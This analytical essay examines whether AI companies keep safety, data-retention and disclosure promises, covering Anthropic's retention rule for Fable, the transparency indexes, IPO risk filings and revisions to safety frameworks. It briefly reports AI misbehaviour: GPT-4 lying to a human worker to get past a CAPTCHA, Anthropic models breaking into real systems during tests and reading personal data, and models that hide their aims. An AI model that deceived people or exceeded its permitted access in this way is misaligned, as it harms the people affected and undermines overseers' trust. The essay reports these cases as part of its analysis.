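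Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as honest users to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the odds are still about 50,000 to 1 that the user is honest. After 20, if each adds independent evidence, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the user is an attacker. A company could calculate these odds by keeping a running score for each account and deleting the text, which would be less intrusive. But it then couldn't search old conversations when it learned of a new kind of attack.

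The monitoring also protects customers. ai.rud.is (2026) pointed to a passage in Anthropic's August risk report about criminals who use a stolen account or access key to attack the customer it belongs to. Anthropic had caught several of these attacks only by looking across requests.

### Why banks, hospitals and law firms objected

Many regulated businesses understood the rule's purpose but still found it hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains some of their reasons. A bank that lets another company hold its data must notify its customers, update contracts and meet internal requirements for storage and audits. Strict rules also govern who may see legally privileged documents, non-public information or reports on drug safety. The bank's own reviewers have the training and clearance for that work, and Anthropic's may not.

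Thieves can steal stored data, and courts can demand it. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it had never kept their data. A promise not to train on their data would not have protected them in the same way.

*If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warned people in those fields about the rule before they put sensitive documents into Fable. Many businesses declined to use the model, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined, since it would have had to expose the secret questions in its reasoning tests. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable over the same issue, according to a headline carried by TechRadar's *Fable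 enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. But the security chiefs of two customers, Databricks and Stripe, endorsed the rule in an early copy of Anthropic's help page.

In June, Anthropic said the rule "carries real costs" with customers, as quoted in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026). In its August risk report, it called retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks but warned of "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Revenue does not easily explain this decision, because Anthropic overrode a promise that valuable customers cared about, partly to protect outsiders, and expected to lose sales by doing so.

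### OpenAI didn't follow

On 19 August, OpenAI told business customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that they could keep zero data retention on its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that would look for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff read them.

The next day Sophia reported for Reuters, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic would still require 30 days' storage but would let businesses keep the data in their own cloud. The source said Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce, so OpenAI's announcement probably didn't start the work, though it may have sped it up.

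Anthropic announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It had consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Kate Jensen, its head of Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention.

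On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that businesses could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, described the system, which was still a public beta. It works in four steps:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's answers go into cloud storage that the customer controls and encrypts with its own keys.
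2. Automated systems scan recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as hacking, biological weapons work or stolen credentials.
3. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates.

### What did the redesign keep?

The table compares the original rule with the exemption and the new system.

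| | June rule | Exemption from 1 September | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic or, for some customers, their cloud provider | Nobody | The customer |
| Who reviews alerts | Approved Anthropic staff | Nobody can review stored conversations | The customer's security team |
| What Anthropic's staff can read | Flagged conversations | No stored conversations | No conversations |
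| Detection across many requests | Yes | Little or none | Yes |

The new system keeps the most important part of the June rule, the ability to connect one request with another. It may work better against stolen keys, because the alert goes directly to the victim. A bank's security team can also tell more easily than Anthropic can whether a suspicious session was an authorised test.

This arrangement's weakness is that the customer investigates itself. If a company's employees use Claude to attack a competitor, the alert goes to their employer, which may prefer to keep quiet. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could have read the conversation and judged it themselves. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. Anthropic said in September that alerts would go directly to customers, but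 did not explain what would happen if a customer ignored one. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own Claude service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, so Anthropic is even further removed.

Some critics thought the new system still didn't give customers enough privacy. Popular AI argued that moving a compulsory copy of the data is different from not having one. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* added that the company's software must still unlock and read the data, even if its employees can't, and that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quoted Anthropic's promise of "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)" for customers, which seems too strong for a system that still requires a stored record.

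The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic called retention essential in mid-August, but exempted eligible customers from it starting on 1 September, almost 12 weeks before the replacement entered public beta. *Covered Models* shows that Anthropic also extended the exemption to Fable 5.2, released on 9 November.

Anthropic did set some limits on the exemption. It didn't cover Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, and it was mainly for customers' internal business applications. Anthropic's filters still checked each request as it arrived, and the company could withdraw the exemption if someone misused it. A large bank is also less likely than an anonymous account to be planning an attack. But criminals can steal a bank's keys, and Anthropic had given that danger as one reason it needed the data.

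It's hard to say how much harm the gap could have done. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, all of it on older or smaller models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Fable's other safeguards may have been enough, in which case the exemption did little harm. But Fable was available for only about two months of that period, and some attacks may have gone unnoticed. The June rule also did not apply to any of the models on which Anthropic found misuse.

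### Did customers improve the safeguard, or did a share sale weaken it?

Anthropic was preparing to go public when it changed the rule. The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026) linked the two, and Forkast described the new system as part of a plan to secure business demand before the IPO.

Investors had reason to care. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic discussed Fable's data retention problems in its S-1, and he listed them among the likely reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter. He also listed unpopular Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI and possible seasonal effects, so the cost of the rule is hard to isolate.

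Fable returned from its government shutdown on 1 July, the first day of the quarter, and the exemption began on 1 September, so the rule was in full force for two of the quarter's three months. If it reduced total sales by 3% during those months, Anthropic lost roughly $340 million in sales. The true figure could be much lower, because customers who rejected Fable could keep buying older Claude models.

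The new system looks like an improvement made with customers. Banks had legal reasons to object that were unrelated to Anthropic's shares, and the company kept monitoring when it could have permanently returned to zero retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, saying the bank helped shape the safeguards because its industry needed them. Customers agreed to pay their cloud providers for the storage, which suggests they valued the result.

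The exemption looks more like a concession to protect sales. A company concerned only with safety would have kept the June rule until its replacement was ready, but Anthropic removed the protection first, less than two weeks after OpenAI offered customers an alternative. The exemption was still in effect when Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and when its shares began trading on 19 November. This doesn't prove that the share sale decided the timing, since a company losing customers to a rival would have the same motive even if it weren't selling shares.

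Anthropic weakened the commitment in September and largely redesigned it in November, if the test is whether people are as safe as before. People a customer might attack are probably less protected than under the June rule, because they now depend on that customer to act on the alert.

### Whose data can the companies train on?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises not to train on business customers' data by default have held, at least in writing. In September 2026, during the dispute, Anthropic wrote that it had never trained on such data without explicit permission "and never will".

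Anthropic's promise to consumers was weaker. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on their new chats and coding sessions unless they opted out, Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. For people who didn't opt out, it extended data retention to five years, about 60 times the 30 days that banks later objected to. Existing users had to choose by 28 September or risk losing access, and nobody could withdraw data once Anthropic had trained on it, according to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*.

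The change covered the free plan and the paid Pro and Max plans. It excluded business, government and education products, as well as developers who used Claude through its programming interface, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Anthropic to train AI models on user chat transcripts unless opt-out* (2025). So paying for Claude wasn't enough to get the stronger promise. A developer who spent $5 a month had it, while a Max subscriber who spent at least $100 had to opt out.

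The division follows the revenue model more closely than what each person pays. Anthropic earns far more from usage fees than from subscriptions, and training on one developer's data would frighten the larger businesses that buy the same service. Consumer chats were useful for training, and individual subscribers had little power to negotiate.

Consumers also had fewer alternatives. Çıtak (2025), in *Claude users must opt out of data training before Sept 28 deadline*, pointed out that Anthropic's new policy resembled the one OpenAI already had for consumers. A subscriber who left Claude for ChatGPT would have had to opt out there too, whereas a bank that objected to the 30-day rule a year later could switch to OpenAI and keep zero data retention.

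## Which promises to publish have lasted?

A bank can refuse to sign a contract until an AI company explains how it handles data. Most people can't bargain this way, so they depend on promises like the one Google made in 2023 to report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model.

Whether a promise to publish pays depends on who uses the information. A buyer comparing models wants test scores, known weaknesses and proof of good security, such as an outside auditor's certificate. Rivals want to know what data a company trained on, which methods it used and how much computing power it needed. Reports of accidents and dangerous abilities mostly help critics, regulators and people suing the company. If revenue determines what companies publish, we would expect the results in the table.

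| Information | Who uses it most | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, known limits, security certificates | Buyers | Held |
| Usage rules and terms | Customers, and the company's own lawyers | Held |
| Training data, methods and computing | Rivals and copyright owners | Dropped |
| Risk assessments and incident reports | Critics, regulators and courts | Weakened |

A bank that builds a product on an AI model may read the model's risk assessment as closely as any critic, so a company that sells to businesses has more reason to publish one.

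### How open are the companies?

A group of researchers, mainly from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, has scored AI companies on their openness since 2023. They hoped to encourage companies to share more, as they explained in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). A company can earn 100 points, one for each item it discloses, such as the size of its training data or its policy on whistleblowers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies for the third edition:

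1. They asked 23 companies to report on all 100 items, and seven did.
2. They wrote reports themselves for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, after searching public documents by hand and with an AI agent.
3. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.
4. Each company saw its draft score and could correct the record or publish more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

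The method is limited because publishing information about water use counts for as much as publishing information about safety tests before release, and because a point shows only that a company published something, not that the information was true.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but the three years aren't directly comparable. In 2023 the researchers used only public information. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 developers submitted their own reports, which disclosed new information on about 17 items each. In 2025 the researchers made the test harder, adding 55 new items and leaving only nine unchanged. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

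Some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. A harder test also can't easily explain why some companies' scores fell so much further than others'.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |

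Meta seems to have stopped explaining how it built its models before it stopped releasing their weights. It lost nearly half its points about a year before it released Muse Spark without the weights.

### What stayed open and what closed?

The next table shows how many of the available points the 13 companies earned, on average, in some of the main categories in 2025.

| Category | Points earned |
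|---|---|
| Safeguards for businesses building on the model | 75% |
| Usage rules | 69% |
| How the company releases and updates models | 69% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Where the training data came from | 31% |
| Computing | 26% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests when they released their model, but only four published results from risk tests. This is close to what the revenue explanation predicts. Wan and colleagues suggested that good capability scores help to sell a model, while reporting risks could invite lawsuits. Even the capability scores are hard to check. A company benefits from a high score even if the test questions were in its model's training data, and none of the 13 disclosed how many were. Only two published the code and prompts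 needed to repeat the tests.

Legal claims over training data can be especially expensive. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue that year, to settle a copyright case brought by authors. A company facing similar claims has little reason to publish a list of the books it used.

OpenAI and Anthropic fit the prediction less well. Each earned three of the five points for risks but only one of the four for capabilities. The capability items were demanding, which explains part of the difference, but both companies still published more about risk than we would expect if they were simply afraid of lawsuits.

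The scores also varied with the type of customer. Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, those that sell to both businesses and consumers 30, and those that sell mainly to consumers 23. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, so they have more use for the details.

But only four companies were in the business group, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. One company that declined to take part argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a business that sells to enterprises. Wan and colleagues concluded that each company's own choices mattered more than the pressures they all share, since IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. Their conclusion is a reasonable objection to the revenue explanation, although IBM also had less to lose by disclosing its methods. It estimated that its model had cost about $10 million to build, and a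 rival spending billions probably wouldn't learn much from how IBM built it.

### Thin, late and missing reports

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, published in May 2020, gave the model's size and described its training data. OpenAI began selling access to the model two weeks later. The technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, included many test scores but left out the model's size, data, hardware and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

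OpenAI withheld information about GPT-4 that would have helped its rivals, but it published a long system card about the model's dangers, which would help its critics. Its testers had found, for example, that GPT-4 could lie to a human worker to get help with a CAPTCHA. Two months later, Google likewise left the size of PaLM 2 out of its own report, and secrecy about such details soon became normal among the leading companies.

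In 2025 safety information also began to come out late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, and was charging developers for it by early April. It published a six-page card on 16 April and added more detail later that month. Google had called the release experimental and said it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Whether or not it was, a company that can sell a product while calling it experimental can choose when its promise to publish takes effect.

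OpenAI began selling GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and said there would be no system card because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. A month later it opened a web page with safety test results for several models, including GPT-4.1, which provided some of the information missing at launch. In July xAI released Grok 4, also without a system card, and published one in August.

OpenAI and Google had capability scores ready on launch day for GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Safety tests take longer to write up, but the companies would probably have finished sooner if they had thought customers would wait for the results.

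### What do the companies publish now?

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model, so a system card for a flagship model is no longer entirely voluntary. The requirement covers the main models the five companies released late in the year.

System cards can still embarrass the companies that write them, as Anthropic found when the card for Claude Fable 5 revealed a hidden safeguard against rival developers.

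Anthropic has also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. It has kept to that schedule, publishing one in February 2026 and another in mid-August, just within the limit. It is less clear that the reports' content has kept the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows it to remove sensitive details, such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. As we would expect, that protects information rivals would want, but METR's review found that some of the omissions also made Anthropic's monitoring look better than it was.

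### Why a share sale makes false statements expensive

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft of the prospectus for its share sale. The company was now preparing to describe its dangers to investors, who could sue if the description misled them.

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in a public offering can claim their losses from the company if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out one needed to avoid misleading them. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, unless they show they checked the facts with reasonable care.

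Suppose a company sells 500 million shares at $100 each, and the price falls to $80 when investors learn that it had hidden a serious accident. The company could owe them up to $10 billion, minus any part of the drop that it can show had another cause. Investors would have a harder time winning damages for a false claim in an ordinary blog post, because they generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

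A company can protect itself at little expense by listing everything that might go wrong, but it can still be sued for describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had warned about privacy failures in general terms but had not disclosed one it had discovered in its social network, Google+. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

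### What Anthropic told its investors

The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists are common in such filings (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), but Anthropic's included some unusual admissions.

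Anthropic warned that models' capabilities could advance faster than it could develop and test the safety measures they need. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to control it. Nolan reported that newer models are also better at hiding their aims, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well aligned they are. Anthropic also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Companies would then still be unable to pay for the harm they cause, which is the problem Shavell described.

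Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, changed the system's settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight.

Anthropic also listed its safety positions among the risks. It told investors that the rules it campaigns for might slow its growth relative to competitors (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). It also warned that its politics could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It still expected to continue its advocacy.

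Anthropic said that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny, and warned that they might impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". If that's true, publishing more than its rivals can put a company at a disadvantage. A law requiring every company to publish the same information would remove that disadvantage.

### More candour or more careful wording?

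The share sale brought out some new facts, including how much of Anthropic's revenue came from customers it had flagged. Companies sometimes publish how many accounts they ban, but no one can tell from that number how much they earn from customers who break the rules. Lansing also argued that once the draft was with regulators, Amodei could hardly deny the dangers in public.

Anthropic wrote much more cautiously about catastrophe. Mowshowitz complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, mocked a passage in which Anthropic said that if flaws spread from one generation of Claude to the next, its ability to deploy "useful AI models could be adversely affected".

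Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. A warning that AI "could" pose an existential risk is compatible with that estimate, but it would be just as accurate if the chance were one in a million. Lawyers may prefer the vaguer version because nobody can later prove it wrong. Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation", which gives its executives a reason to be careful elsewhere. In September, the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to an answer when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". But he also called publicly for a slowdown that month, so he was clearly still willing to speak out despite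 the share sale.

A deeper problem is that a prospectus exists to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic covered AI's risks to its shareholders but not the risks its products pose to everyone else. The filing mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned workers losing their skills. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposed a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

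Anthropic has a legal reason to consider this because it is a public benefit corporation. It has told investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Delaware law also requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti noted that Anthropic's reports so far describe its efforts more than their results.

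Other critics thought no disclosure would be enough. On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. Anthropic had already told investors about much of that danger. Securities law can punish a company for hiding a risk, but it doesn't stop it from taking a risk it has disclosed.

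Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 and will be its first since it gained public shareholders. If the company gives less detail about its failures than it did in August, fear of lawsuits will be one plausible reason.

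## Does revenue explain the record better than law, ownership or staff?

Revenue explains which promises come under pressure better than ownership or staff do, but governments can override a company's financial incentives, and competition can lead a company to break a promise under any revenue model. The evidence comes mostly from famous cases, though two studies also cover promises that never made the news.

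### How well did companies keep their promises to the White House?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies against eight commitments. Seven of the companies made the commitments in July 2023, and the other nine joined later. The paper turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

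The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This seems strange at first, because companies have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights. Weights can cost billions of dollars to produce, and a thief could run the model without paying.

The explanation is that Wang and colleagues scored only public evidence of what companies did. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything, and describing defences in detail may help attackers. The 17% is therefore very weak evidence of how safe the weights are. High scores need the same caution, because OpenAI came first over a period in which it failed to give its safety team the computing power it had promised, a separate pledge that the study didn't cover.

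A company's revenue model doesn't predict its overall score very well. The six highest-scoring companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) make their money in very different ways. All six scored at least 60% and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. Being a large, closely watched AI developer seems to have mattered more than how the company made money.

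### What happens when companies rewrite their safety frameworks?

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and followed individual promises through twelve revisions by seven of those developers. The dataset has 710 commitments, including new ones. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the company had to do, for example by turning "will" into "may" or raising a threshold.

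Existing promises changed materially 306 times, and 75% of those changes weakened a promise, removed it or moved it to another document. That percentage excludes the 173 promises the companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48%. Neither figure accounts for how important each promise is, and deleting one promise to stop training could easily matter more than adding ten about paperwork.

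Companies were also less open about weakening their promises than about strengthening them. Zhu compared each change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and found that companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. For example, OpenAI replaced a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing with a clause that left outside testing to its own discretion. It did not mention this change in any of the twelve items in its changelog. Meta was more open, stating in its changelog that the consequence of a "high" risk rating had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

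The gap nearly disappears if vague mentions count as announcements, which is a matter of judgement. On that count, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings went unmentioned. For example, Google said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but one of the changes removed a numerical example from a threshold.

Zhu used Claude for the first round of coding and for the later checks, and no other person coded the documents independently. Different Claude models may make the same mistakes, and Claude was assessing documents written by Anthropic and its competitors. Two other Claude models' agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.92 on how a promise had changed, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 75% is therefore more reliable than the comparison between 70% and 52%.

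### Can the framework data test the revenue explanation?

If revenue determines which promises last, companies should weaken the ones that can delay a sale and keep the ones that protect their own property. Zhu sorted the changes by type of promise, and the table compares some of those types with that prediction.

| Type of promise | Material changes | Not clearly announced | Expected if revenue decides |
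|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do after a bad test result | 60 | 53% | Weakened |
| What it publishes about its tests | 47 | 69% | Weakened where critics would use the information |
| How it runs the tests | 65 | 72% | Redesigned to cost less |
| Access for outside testers | 20 | 59% | Weakened |
| Security | 34 | 55% | Held |

These numbers can't settle the question because they combine weakenings with strengthenings and additions, and they don't show how many promises of each type there were to begin with. The 34 changes to security, for example, could all be improvements. Zhu has released the coding sheet, so another researcher could work out how often each type was weakened.

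The results by company are more suggestive. The next table is calculated from Zhu's counts.

| Company | Main source of revenue | Material changes to existing promises | Weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Businesses and consumers who use its models | 32 | 94% |
| Anthropic | Businesses that use its models | 117 | 88% |
| xAI | Mixed | 66 | 65% |
| Google | Advertisers | 39 | 59% |
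| Meta | Advertisers | 24 | 46% |

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue from selling AI, so a rule that delays a model hurts them more than it hurts an advertising company. Together they loosened 89% of the promises they changed, compared with 54% for Google and Meta. That fits the revenue explanation. But OpenAI and Anthropic also published their first frameworks in 2023, before the others, and Anthropic's included the promise to pause, so they may have had more room to loosen their promises. Five companies are too few to separate these explanations, and Zhu didn't trace every revision.

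### When does law decide?

The case for law is strongest when a government intervenes directly. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after export controls had already taken two Anthropic models off the market. Both companies had to comply, even though their customers and finances differ.

Ordinary legislation is less strict. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But each company writes its own framework and can loosen it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety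 frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in as revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. A company that considered only the fine would break almost any promise that lost it a sale.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). At its November rate of sales, OpenAI could be fined up to $1.5 billion. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) explains that the companies behind the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. But the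 EU unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a company thought it had a 2% chance of getting caught, a $1.5 billion fine would have an expected cost of $30 million.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's rules by signing its Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office with a changelog.

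Legal duties can even weaken a voluntary promise. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the legal minimum, and wrote in its changelog that the aim was to "align with regulatory obligations".

Anthropic moved some of its promises into a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, first published less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had described plans for independent security tests by leading experts. Version 3.0 left these out, and in the compliance document Anthropic says more loosely that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Moving a promise into a document that regulators read could make it easier to enforce. But Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account of the revision about where the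 promise had gone, and by the time of the study Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance document.

Across all the revisions Zhu traced, 78% of changes before 2026 weakened a promise, compared with 72% afterwards. The difference is small, and so are both groups of revisions, so there is little sign so far that SB 53 has stopped companies from loosening their frameworks.

Law also isn't independent of revenue, because companies lobby over its contents. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry, giving up provisions on safety and liability. Liability is one of the few things that would make a company pay for harm to outsiders. California is still working out how to apply the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its choices to affect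 AI governance well beyond the state.

Older kinds of law may matter more. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company had misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). In the suit, he calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and its safety claims deceptive (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). If Bonta wins, an AI company that doesn't live up to its safety claims could lose far more than $1 million. Lawyers at other companies might respond by making sure their companies claim less about safety.

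Even the lead lawmakers behind the three state laws don't think legislation is enough. In a September 2026 statement (New York State Assembly, 2026), they called on the AI companies to agree among themselves on a pace of development, and said this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Can owners protect a promise?

Anthropic has the most elaborate protection against shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses most of its directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share giving the seven co-founders their majority of the general vote lapses only when fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days. Public shareholders generally can't change the result of any vote.

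These arrangements could save a promise that investors dislike. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) gives the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have had more freedom to refuse. But the article also reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide for itself whether it is benefiting society.

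The trust existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and didn't prevent the change, though its trustees may have agreed with the company's reasons. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and he notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The original design gave investors a similar safeguard by letting a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust, and the required majority grew over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

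The founders also have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80%, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

Voting control lets founders keep an unprofitable promise if they want to, but it hasn't done much to preserve promises at other companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin do at Alphabet. Both companies relaxed their bans on military use, though no other shareholder could have forced them to.

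OpenAI changed its structure to suit its investors, but kept its nonprofit in control while state officials were watching. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Later investors made part of their funding conditional on a more conventional structure, and in October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps and turned the company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI had planned to end that control too, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

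Formal control had also failed in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days.

### Do staff hold companies to their word?

That episode is probably the best evidence that AI staff have power, though they used it to restore a chief executive, not to defend a safety promise. Employees who own shares also have some of the same interests as investors. Many OpenAI staff were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and its collapse would have endangered the deal.

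Staff have also defended a safety promise successfully, most famously in 2018, when protests ended Google's work on Project Maven. In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, but nine months later Google deleted its ban on weapons work. By then the cloud business was a much larger part of Google's revenue, which may be why staff pressure no longer worked.

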